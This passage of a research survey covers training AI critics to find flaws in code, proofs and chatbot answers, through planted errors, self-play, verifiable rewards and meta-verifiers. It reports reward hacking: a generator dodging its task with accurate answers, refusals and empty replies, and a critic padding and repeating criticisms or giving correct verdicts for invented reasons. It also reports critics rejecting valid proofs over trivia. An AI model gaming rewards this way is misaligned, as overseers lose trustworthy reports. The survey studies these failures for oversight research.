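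When Tang and colleagues trained it on critiques of mistakes that other models made naturally, the figure rose to about 55.1%, and it reached 58.3% if the model had seen a correct solution while writing those critiques. Planted mistakes may have worked less well because, in their case studies, the model repeatedly planted the same few simple errors, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables.

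*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a related failure. The researchers trained three small models on worked multiplication and Sudoku problems. A fifth of the problems contained one to four inserted errors, which the models had to learn to recognise and correct. This did not teach the models to correct their own errors.

#### Rewarding flaws that the critic misses

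Other groups also trained the planting model, so that its flaws would become harder to detect. In *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model called the sneaky generator replaces a correct step in a model-written maths solution with a wrong one. The critic then says whether the step is correct and explains why. If the critic catches the error, it receives a reward of +1 and the generator receives −1, and if it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

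This game works only if the planted errors are real. To check them, Chen and colleagues have another model finish the solution many times from the original step and many times from the altered one. They count the altered step as an error only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeed and none from the altered step do. This indirect check favours errors that matter, but it would reject a real error that the other model tends to correct, and it could accept a valid step that happens to lead that model to a wrong answer.

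Both the generator and the critic had 7 billion parameters. The researchers tested the critic on ProcessBench, a collection of model-written maths solutions in which people had marked the errors. The critic's average recall, with correct and incorrect steps weighted equally, was 70.8% before the game, 76.8% after one round of training and 77.7% after two. The errors in ProcessBench occurred naturally, so what the critic learned from planted errors carried over to natural ones.

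Most of the gain came in the first round, when the critic faced a generator that had not yet trained against it. The test also scores only the critic's verdict on each step, so a critic can score well while giving a wrong explanation.

How evenly the generator and critic were matched affected the results. After the first round, the generator fooled the critic only 13.2% of the time, and training the critic on data from this lopsided game lowered its score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers got their best result by pairing the newer generator with the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. CriticGPT's contractors had faced a similar problem, since a bug that every critique catches teaches the reward model little.

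#### When the planter stops planting

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, trained a detector to find claims that a source document does not support. A second model, the generator, wrote the unsupported claims, and its reward depended on how often the detector caught them. If the detector catches a claim in a fraction $a$ of ten attempts, the generator's basic reward is

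$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = 0 \\ 1 - a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the detector catches a flawed claim in one of ten attempts, the generator receives a reward of 0.9. If the detector catches it in nine of ten, the reward is 0.1. The generator receives no reward for a claim the detector never catches, which steers it away from flaws that are too hard to learn from.

With this reward alone, the generator wrote accurate answers instead of planting flaws, and it scored well because the detector usually found nothing wrong with them. Yang and colleagues therefore required each planted answer either to leave out the known correct answer or to name something that appears in neither the question nor the document. The generator then started refusing questions or giving empty replies, which also leave out the correct answer, so the researchers added a penalty for those. In a later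 test without the requirement, none of the ten outputs they sampled contained a false claim, compared with 90% under the full set of checks. Ten outputs is a very small sample, but the difference is large enough to be convincing.

Retraining the generator mattered as much as checking it. On a benchmark that combines 11 sets of documents and claims, a detector had an F1 score of 82.5 without self-play and 84.4 after two rounds against a generator that kept adapting. Against a fixed generator, with the same amount of training, its score rose to 83.3 in the first round and then fell to 73.6 in the second. Tang and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained on repetitive planted errors.

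Self-play provides modest gains compared with human labels. On RAGTruth, a set of model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported claims, a 7-billion-parameter detector fine-tuned directly on human labels reached an F1 of 78.9. One round of self-play raised its F1 to 80.5. A detector that generated its own reasoning, with human labels used only to filter its attempts, reached 74.3 after three rounds of self-play.

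Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, report larger gains, with 16.8% to 31.4% higher accuracy at diagnosing errors in maths than baselines such as GPT-4o. Their game also pairs a model that hides errors with one that looks for them. But the second model receives the reference answer along with the flawed solution, so much of its job is to compare the two, which a critic of new work can't do because it has no reference answer.

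#### Flaws from other sources

In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a program plants bugs without a language model. It takes the correct solution to a short Python exercise and changes one thing, such as a comparison, constant or condition. The researchers kept only the altered versions that failed a test the original passed, which gave them 7,358 confirmed bugs. Half of the prompts in their reinforcement learning set show correct code, because a critic that sees only buggy programs can get full reward by objecting to everything. The planted bugs are easy to produce and certain to be real, but reviewers in Mahmud's hardware tests caught this kind of one-place edit more easily than the bugs models wrote themselves.

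People can also improve the flaws that models plant. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions for research on oversight, researchers prompted models to introduce errors into some of the solutions. Experts then reviewed the results, rewrote some of them and described what was wrong. This should produce more varied errors than prompting alone, but it uses expert time that having models plant the flaws was meant to save.

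Work on agents that repair software suggests another source of flaws for training critics. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) trains a bug-planting agent that is rewarded most for bugs that a repair agent fixes only occasionally, much as in the detector's game. It also reuses failed repairs as new bugs, on the grounds that developers often introduce bugs this way.

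In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) collect accidental bugs instead of planting them. They ask a coding agent to add a feature to an existing program and keep the cases in which it breaks the program's tests. They argue that deliberate bugs tend to look unlike real ones, and that their accidental bugs are closer to what people produce when editing code. Repair agents trained on 1,200 of these bugs did 2% better than agents trained on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. This small gain may not carry over to critics, because a repair agent usually starts from a report that something is broken, whereas a critic has to notice the problem without being told there is one.

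## Training a critic on outcomes that can be checked

Planting flaws and ranking critiques takes people a lot of time, and rankings can reward style as well as substance. For some work, a program can compute the reward instead. Running a test suite shows whether a critic was right to call a function buggy, and running it again after a revision shows whether the critique led to a better function. Neither result shows whether the specific flaws the critic reported exist. Researchers have tried to check them by comparing the critique with one a person wrote, or by having a second model review the reported flaws.

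### Rewarding the right verdict

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, gave a model a programming question and a candidate solution. The model wrote a critique and ended with a verdict $c$, either True (the solution is correct) or False. If $c^*$ is the right verdict, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = c^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To get the correct verdicts, the researchers ran each candidate solution, written by another model, on up to 30 tests. They labelled a solution True if it passed more than 80% of them, because slow tests sometimes timed out and failed a correct program. A program that fails five of 30 tests can therefore still count as correct, and a critic that rejects it loses the reward. The researchers also discarded long test inputs to save time, so some programs that break only on large inputs are probably labelled True as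 well.

Ruan and colleagues used critique training mainly to make a model better at programming. They mixed critique tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a program and its reward is the share of tests the program passes. The table shows how the mix affected a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on code-writing benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
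| None beyond the starting model | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning only | 45.7 |
| 20% critique tasks | 47.2 |
| 50% critique tasks | 46.2 |
| Critique tasks only | 44.5 |

Training on critiques alone did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, and no better than leaving the model as it was. Ruan and colleagues suggest that too much of this training makes the model good at judging programs but worse at writing complete ones. Every benchmark in the table tests writing code, so the scores don't measure how well the model finds flaws in other people's code.

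Another experiment came closer to testing the model's judgement. The model wrote ten solutions to each problem and critiqued each one 64 times, and the researchers kept the solution with the most True verdicts. This did not improve the results.

The reward depends only on the critic's final verdict, so a critic that guesses at random earns it half the time. If the labels are uneven, always giving the more common one earns it more often. The model that wrote the candidate solutions solved only 32% of the problems on its first try. If the labels had a similar mix, a critic that always answered False would earn the reward about two-thirds of the time without reading any code. *Honesty Is a Race* avoided this problem by using correct programs in half of its training prompts.

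*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often models give a flawed critique when their verdict is correct. The models read two answers to a question, criticise both and pick the better one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on verdicts alone.

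This mismatch was rare on maths problems. A model seldom reaches the right number through invalid reasoning, whereas guessing picks the better of two answers half the time. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed when it did not resemble a human critique of the same answers, so some of the "flawed" critiques may have made other true points.

### Rewarding a better revision

A critique should help the author fix the work, so another approach is to reward the critic when the revised answer is right. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested this on maths problems with known answers. An author model writes a first answer $y$ to question $x$, the critic writes a critique $c$, and the same author model writes a revision $y'$. Only the critic learns. Let $r_{\text{oracle}}$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest reward is then

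$$r_{\text{refine}} = r_{\text{oracle}}(x, y')$$

Xi and colleagues compared this revision reward with two variants. The improvement reward subtracts the score of the first answer, and the correction reward gives most credit for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

| First answer → revision | Revision reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
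| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three rewards worked well on its own. Critics trained with the revision or improvement reward became too cautious, so the author model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but did not fix many more wrong answers. The critic trained with the correction reward prompted more fixes, but also more changes to answers that had been right. Each reward made the critic better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind.

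The improvement reward is the revision reward minus a term that depends only on the first answer, which the critic can't change, so both favour the same critiques. The correction reward can favour different ones, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose a critic can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and one in five of its objections flips the answer, in either direction. In these experiments, the small author model got about 66% of grade-school maths problems right unaided. If the critic objects to everything, it fixes about 7% of the answers (a fifth of the 34% that are wrong) and spoils about 13% (a fifth of the 66% that are right). It therefore does better by approving everything under the revision and improvement rewards, but by objecting to everything under the correction reward, which adds 1 for a fix and subtracts only 0.2 for a spoiled answer.

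The remedy was to train the critic's judgement first. In stage I, Xi and colleagues rewarded the critic only for the right verdict on the first answer, as Ruan and colleagues had done. Call this reward $r_{\text{dis}}$. In stage II they maximised

$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{dis}} - \beta_2\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{I}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{II}})$$

Here $\beta_1$ is 0.2, so the verdict still has some weight. The last term is a penalty that grows as the stage II critic $\pi_{\text{II}}$ moves away from the stage I critic $\pi_{\text{I}}$.

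The natural comparison is with CTRL, which Xie and colleagues introduced in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). CTRL rewards the critic through the author's revisions, with no separate reward for the verdict. It was originally used on code, but Xi and colleagues ran it on their own maths tasks. The table gives results for 3-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of competition problems.

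| Critic | Revised answers correct | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| No critic (first answers) | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation of written critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL, stage I only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Critique-RL, stage II only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

CTRL's verdicts were barely better than those of a critic trained by imitation, which fits the claim that a reward for revisions does little to improve judgement. However, the comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, and it tested CTRL on a type of task that Xie and colleagues had not built it for. Including the verdict reward at some stage mattered more than the order of the stages, since skipping stage I lowered the score on revised answers by only one percentage point. Better judgement also improved revised answers fairly little, as the two-stage critic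 beat CTRL by 13.5 points on verdicts but by 2.5 points on revised answers.

A critic can also make an author model less accurate. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions, a 7-billion-parameter author's accuracy was 63.4%. The imitation-trained critic lowered this to 59.5%, while the two-stage critic raised it from 63.4% to 65.8%.

#### Critics that write the solution themselves

The revision reward does not depend on how the critique led to the better answer. Suppose the author model makes an error in step 5 of a calculation. A critic can earn full reward by solving the problem itself and writing "the answer should be 24", if the author model copies it. It can also earn full reward by objecting to step 2, which was correct, if the objection prompts the author model to start again and get the right answer. Neither critique would help a person find the error, and the first gives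 them two answers to check instead of one.

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much copying from a critic can contribute to a coding agent's success. The agents had to fix reported problems in real software projects, and every five or ten steps a critic read the work so far and commented on it. An agent based on the open model Qwen3-32B solved 8.8% of the tasks without a critic. It solved 26.8% when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 acted as critic and gave only high-level advice, and 40.6% when Opus could also suggest specific commands and code.

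Gandhi and colleagues checked where the code came from in a sample of 50 tasks, with a critique every five steps. When the critiques were detailed, more than 30% of the lines in the agent's final submission came straight from the critic in 23 tasks. When they were high-level, this happened in one task. The researchers call this "backseat driving". If the critic were rewarded for the share of tasks solved, training would favour critics that write the code.

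They avoided this by not training on outcomes. Their own critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate high-level critiques from Opus. The researchers kept those critiques whether or not the agent went on to solve the task, reasoning that success depended more on the agent than on the advice. The smaller critic then wrote ten critiques at a time, a language model picked the best and worst based on correctness and clarity, and the critic trained on these pairs.

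The best of these critics raised the share of solved tasks by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points across six agents, all much larger than the critics. Before training, 19.3% of the 8-billion-parameter critic's outputs contained commands with no basis in the agent's record, and none did afterwards. But Opus was both the teacher and the judge of the training pairs, so the critics probably miss the same flaws it does.

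Small critics also did slightly better when they learned from high-level critiques than from detailed ones (13.8% against 12.6% of tasks solved with one agent, 25.2% against 24.6% with another). These gaps are only six and three tasks out of 500, so the evidence is weak. It does suggest that a small critic loses little by leaving the code to the agent, whereas an Opus-sized critic loses a lot. That loss may be acceptable in a critic meant to help people judge work, because much of the higher score with detailed critiques came from the critic doing the work itself.

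### Rewarding resemblance to a human critique

Most open-ended work has no test suite or known answer, so Wang and colleagues used human judgments from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two chatbot answers and wrote down what was wrong with them. They trained a critic to pick the answer people preferred, with a bonus when its critique resembled the one a person wrote.

To score the resemblance, a separate model (OpenAI's GPT-5 mini) extracted the main arguments from the human critique $h$ and the critic's critique $\hat{c}$, leaving out nitpicks. It then compared the two sets. Precision here is the share of the critic's arguments that match the person's, recall is the share of the person's arguments that the critic made, and $S(h, \hat{c})$ is their F1 score. The reward is

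$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the critic picks the worse answer} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if it picks the better answer and } S(h, \hat{c}) > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if it picks the better answer and } S(h, \hat{c}) \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus.

#### How the critic gamed the score

Wang and colleagues first used recall instead of F1 as the training reward. The critic learned to write too many criticisms, since each extra one might match something the person had said, and none could lower the score. The reward rose while performance on benchmarks fell. This is over-optimisation, in which training against an imperfect score raises the score but lowers real quality.

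Using F1 stopped the critic from producing too many criticisms, because every unmatched criticism lowers precision. But when the researchers trained the critic for much longer, it began to repeat the same criticism. Its outputs became very long, the bonus rose implausibly, and the critic picked the better answer less often.

An example shows how repetition could pay. Suppose a person made two points about an answer. The critic makes two as well, one of which matches. Its precision and recall are both 50%, so its F1 is 0.5 and it just misses the bonus. Now it repeats the matching point three more times. If the scoring model counts each repetition, four of five criticisms match, precision is 80%, and F1 rises to

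$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

The critic now gets the bonus without finding anything new. Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. This closes a loophole they had noticed, but the critic may well find others with further training. Their experience is a good reason to track the length of critiques and the number of distinct points during training, and to keep an outside benchmark that is not used in the reward.

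#### What the bonus achieved

With the final reward, a 7-billion-parameter critic averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks of judging answers, compared with 61.6% for the same critic trained without the bonus. (The paper prints the higher average as 64.8%, which does not match its seven scores.) The critiques seem to have improved too. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite answers using only the points in the critiques. On a coding benchmark, 87.2% of the rewritten answers were correct with critiques from the bonus-trained critic, compared with 82.3% when the critic had trained on picks alone. On maths the gain was smaller, from 67.0% to 68.4%. As with any revision score, a critique can raise these results by supplying the solution.

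Human critiques are expensive, and only some of the 164,000 training comparisons had them. For the rest, the researchers trained a reward model to predict the bonus from the critic's output. They had to keep retraining it because a frozen version became less accurate as the critic's style changed.

Under this reward, if the critic reports a serious flaw that the human-written critique missed, the flaw counts as unmatched and lowers precision. So the critic learns to leave out what people leave out, as Saunders and colleagues' critic probably learned to do through imitation. Rewarding resemblance to human critiques is therefore a reasonable way to teach a critic what people care about, but a poor way to make it better than they are at finding flaws.

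### Checking the reported flaws

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and a test suite cannot run it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for proofs by asking mathematicians to score model-written ones. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof scored 0. The critic, which the paper calls a verifier, lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives its own score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, the basic reward is

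$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because its last step is wrong. The critic also gives it 0, but blames a nonexistent gap in step 3. Its reward is $1 - |0 - 0| = 1$, the maximum. This loophole exists only for flawed proofs, because a critic loses reward if it invents a flaw in a sound proof and marks it down. A critic trained this way could learn to score proofs accurately while still giving unreliable reasons, which could mislead a reader who relies on those reasons to find the error.

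Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a second model that judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians first graded a set of critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1 for quality, and the meta-verifier trained to reproduce those grades. The critic's full reward then became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

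$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output contains a list of problems and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms are multiplied, the critic that gave the right score for an invented reason now gets a reward of 0, as long as the meta-verifier detects the invention. If the score is right but the reasons are only partly sound, the reward is 0.5.

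On held-out proofs, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier graded the critiques, and training had rewarded the critic for earning high grades from it. Some of the rise could therefore come from critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly but a mathematician would not. Expert grades of critiques from before and after training would have shown whether the critiques had really improved.

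#### Replacing the experts

Shao and colleagues then used the same idea to label new proofs automatically. For each proof, the critic wrote several independent critiques, and several runs of the meta-verifier voted on each critique that reported a problem. If enough critiques that gave the lowest score survived the vote, the proof received that score. If none of the reported problems survived, it received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling. The paper reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no number.

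The process assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that many attempts will find what a single attempt misses. If each independent critique has a 5% chance of catching a particular error, 64 critiques will all miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the critic cannot recognise that kind of error at all, 64 critiques are no better than one. The proof is then wrongly labelled 1, meaning sound, and the next version of the critic trains on that label. The meta-verifier can't correct this because it only checks flaws the critic reports.

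There is some outside evidence that the system works. Shao and colleagues trained an author model against the critic (a later section covers the risks of this practice), and mathematicians graded the model's final proofs. With a very large amount of computation, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. This shows that the critic was a useful guide for writing competition proofs, but it doesn't measure how often the flaws the critic reports are real.

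#### Giving the meta-verifier an answer key

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs, but gave the meta-verifier more information. Mathematicians read 888 model-written proofs in full, marked the first fatal error and any minor ones in each, and explained what was wrong. The meta-verifier, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compares a critic's verdict, the errors it located and its reasoning with the mathematicians' notes, and grades the match on a four-level scale. Its grades agreed with experts' 96.7% of the time.

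Scoring only a critic's verdicts can overstate how well it finds flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. In Mahmud's test on short hardware modules, only 6% of the correct "buggy" verdicts had the wrong reason. The difference suggests that checking the reasons matters more as the work gets longer and harder.

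Kong and colleagues trained their own critic on about 2,000 expert-annotated proofs, using the meta-verifier's grade as the reward. Because they had picked difficult cases, most of the proofs contained errors, and a critic trained on them alone might have learned to reject everything. So they had models repair some of the flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that passed a check by strong models.

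The finished system runs the critic eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. It scored 82.1 on held-out proofs, which the researchers say is well above GPT-5.5. Because the score is based only on verdicts and also depends on the eight-run rule, it does not show how much the meta-verifier's reward contributed.

### Who checks the meta-verifier

Kong and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b as their meta-verifier, although it is a weak critic. When it judged proofs itself, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones, and only 32.0% for reasons that matched the experts'. When given the experts' notes, it graded other critics almost as an expert would. This supports the idea that a limited checker can supervise a stronger critic, but here people had already found the errors.

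A meta-verifier for new work has no human critique to compare against. Wang and colleagues tested how much one helps, using 49 critiques of chatbot answers that they had labelled by hand. Without a human critique, GPT-5 mini judged 49% of them correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73%. Scoring each critique by its similarity to the main points of a human one raised these figures to 86% and 92%. The sample is small, and unlike the meta-verifier Shao and colleagues built, these models had no special training for the task. Still, an untrained model may do little better than chance when it judges critiques without a reference.

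Training the meta-verifier raises the same problem as training the critic. Shao and colleagues rewarded the meta-verifier for reproducing the experts' grades. Like the critic, it writes out the problems it finds before giving a grade, so it can earn full reward with the right grade and an invented explanation. This does less damage than it would in the critic, because the critic's training uses only the meta-verifier's grade, but the meta-verifier's explanations remain unchecked. A third model could check them, but its output would need checking too.

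In practice, the chain ends with people who grade a sample. The sample needs to include recent critiques, because the critic keeps changing. It also needs to include flawed proofs or programs that the whole system accepted, because a meta-verifier checks only the flaws that the critic reports.

The table matches each kind of work with the reward that suits it best on this evidence.

| Work under review | Reward that suits it | What can still go wrong | Who checks the checker |
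|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a test suite | The right verdict, with a second reward for better revisions once the verdicts are reliable | The critic gives a false reason or writes the fix itself. Weak tests mislabel buggy code as correct. | A test that reproduces the reported bug, where one exists, and otherwise a programmer |
| Proofs | Agreement with an expert's score, multiplied by a meta-verifier's grade of the reasons | The critic and meta-verifier share a blind spot, or the critic learns to please the meta-verifier | Mathematicians. Kong and colleagues measured 96.7% agreement, with expert notes as a reference. |
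| Open-ended work, such as chatbot answers | Resemblance to a human critique, scored by F1 with a check for repetition | The critic learns to leave out whatever the annotators missed | People who label a sample of critiques by hand (only 49 in Wang and colleagues' test) |

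## Choosing how much the critic reports

After a critic is trained, the people running it can still adjust how much it reports. McAleese and colleagues did this by generating many critiques and changing the rule for picking one. Other researchers ran the same check several times, told the model how strict to be, or used more computation per review.

### Searching for longer critiques

McAleese and colleagues added a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search to get longer critiques from CriticGPT without too many false claims. The procedure builds each critique around quotations from the answer, which they call highlights.

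1. The search begins the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to quote part of the answer and comment on it. It samples four critiques this way.
2. The reward model scores the critiques, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search removes the signal that ends each of these two and adds another quotation marker, which forces the critic to comment on something more. It samples four continuations of each.
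4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the search has run four rounds.

The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight, which makes 28 per answer. From all 28, the search picks the critique $c$ with the highest value of

$$r(c) + w \, h(c)$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score, $h(c)$ is the number of highlights and $w$ is a length bonus. Suppose the best critique with two highlights scores 1.0, the best with four scores 0.8 and the best with six scores 0.1. With no bonus, the search picks the one with two highlights. With $w = 0.2$ the totals are 1.4, 1.6 and 1.3, so it picks four highlights, and with $w = 0.5$ it picks six. A larger bonus accepts a bigger drop in the reward model's opinion of the critique in exchange for each extra comment.

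The researchers tried four values of $w$, which produced critiques averaging about two, three, four and five highlights. Critiques with more highlights were more comprehensive but also contained more hallucinated flaws and nitpicks. CriticGPT uses the four-highlight setting by default, and changing the setting requires no retraining.

The search can't make up for a weaker critic. McAleese and colleagues also ran it on ordinary ChatGPT, using their critique reward model. ChatGPT's critiques improved, but even its most cautious setting averaged four highlights, and no setting reached CriticGPT's precision.

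Nobody knows which point on the curve is best for human raters, because collecting ratings and training a chat model separately at each setting was too expensive. Four highlights is therefore a middle setting that hasn't been shown to be the best one. The researchers also measured the curve on code with known bugs. Every candidate in the search contains at least one highlight, even when the code is sound, so the false-alarm rate on sound code could be much worse than the curve suggests.

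One remedy is to use reward model scores to choose which critiques people see. When McAleese and colleagues prioritised answers whose critiques had high reward scores, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer hallucinated ones.

### Rejecting work if any check finds a flaw

A critic can also read the same work several times, with the work passing only if every check passes it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, named this pessimistic verification. If one check catches a flaw with probability $q$ and wrongly rejects sound work with probability $F$, then $k$ independent checks

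- catch the flaw with probability $1 - (1-q)^k$, and
- reject sound work with probability $1 - (1-F)^k$.

Take a critic that catches 40% of flaws and has a 5% false-alarm rate. Eight checks give

$$1 - 0.6^8 \approx 0.98 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

so the critic now catches about 98% of flawed work and rejects about 34% of sound work. The last column of the table shows how many of its rejections are correct if half the work is flawed.

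| Checks | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| 2 | 64% | 10% | 87% |
| 4 | 87% | 19% | 82% |
| 8 | 98% | 34% | 74% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 56% | 64% |

With sixteen checks instead of eight, the critic catches hardly any more flaws and rejects another 22% of the sound work. Under majority voting, where at least five of the eight checks must reject the work, it catches only 17% of flaws, fewer than with a single check. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting made almost no difference on model-written competition proofs, while rejecting a proof on any objection worked steadily better with more checks.

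The arithmetic assumes that the checks are independent, but eight runs of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Kong and colleagues measured the effect on 94 held-out proofs. In a single pass, their critic rejected 77.0% of the flawed proofs and accepted 81.4% of the valid ones. Eight independent passes with those rates would reject practically every flawed proof and accept only 19% of the valid ones ($0.814^8$). In practice, eight passes rejected only 85.0% of the flawed proofs and still accepted 79.4% of the valid ones.

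Repeated runs reach the same limit on harder work. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers containing errors that their authors had later corrected. After eight runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had missed roughly 40% of those errors. Mathematicians also refereed 16 AI-written proofs and found 24 errors. The stronger GPT-5.5 found 54% of these in one run and barely any more when it repeated the check.

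#### Making the checks differ

Extra checks can be more useful if each examines something different. Huang and colleagues have the model read the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks, and obviously bad proofs need only one. With GPT-5 mini on 300 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, this rejected 84.2% of the flawed proofs, up from about 68% for a single reading (inferred from the paper's combined score). The share of valid proofs accepted fell from 92.3% to 85.7%.

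Part of that fall came from errors in the answer key. The researchers read up to 20 of the "valid" proofs that each model had rejected. For GPT-5, nine of 20 contained a critical error that the human graders had missed, nine had a minor one, and only two rejections made no sense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller open model, 18 of 20 rejections made no sense. Rejecting on any objection is therefore much safer with a strong critic, though the method's inventors judged these cases themselves.

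Barkallah and colleagues first have a model rewrite the proof as short steps, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and check every step separately. On the refereed proofs, this found 66% of the errors in one run and 71% with repeated checks, at about the same precision as the plain reading in a single run. There were only 24 errors, so the gap between 54% and 66% is about three errors, but the method also did better on the 100 papers.

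#### Setting the strictness

Some false rejections happen because the critic judges a real but trivial problem too harshly. When Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected, they attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or choice of notation as a serious error. Adding more checks would lead to more rejections of this kind.

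In the step-by-step method, a separate model receives all the complaints and a written description of how strict to be, then decides which ones count. An author about to publish may want to hear about every typo, while someone using the critic to reward an author model probably doesn't.

### Paying for more effort

Many recent models have an effort setting that controls how much they think, run tools and write before answering. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang tested whether more effort makes a model a better code reviewer (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 2026). Three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) each reviewed the same 90 changes to Django, a Python web framework, at low, medium and high effort, for 810 reviews in all.

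Coding agents wrote the 90 patches to fix reported issues, and all 90 passed the original benchmark's tests. The researchers counted 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests, and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but had no internet access and did not see the stricter tests. The researchers prompted the reviewers to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

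| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
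| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Extra effort mostly reduced misses without adding many false alarms, so it improves the critic rather than just trading misses for false alarms. Haiku at medium effort was the exception, rejecting seven of the 35 correct patches, compared with two at low effort and four at high. With so few correct patches, these rates are imprecise.

Raising Opus's effort from low to medium caught 11 more wrong patches, and going from medium to high caught one more. In 18 of the 90 low-effort reviews, Opus did no separate thinking, and it passed the patch each time.

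Shen and colleagues also had Opus repeat its high-effort review of 20 patches, and none of the verdicts changed. The true rate of change could still be as high as about 16%, but the result is a bad sign for repeated checks, which can't help if every run gives the same verdict. Anyone considering them can first run the critic a few times on a sample to see how often its verdict changes.

#### Reviews that named the defect and passed the patch

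Across all nine settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. At high effort, Opus named the defect in its comments on 36 of the 55 wrong patches (65%), but accepted 14 of those 36. Someone who read only the verdict and the reasons for rejection would have learned of the defect in 22 cases (40%).

These reviewers had found the defect and judged that it didn't matter enough to block the patch. They may often have been right. A model that labelled the patches for the study judged that in 32 of the 55 wrong ones, the stricter test checks behaviour that the reported issue did not require. Without those 32, the study no longer shows that high effort beats low effort for any model. In 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches, the reviewer pointed to a real defect that the project's official fix also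 has.

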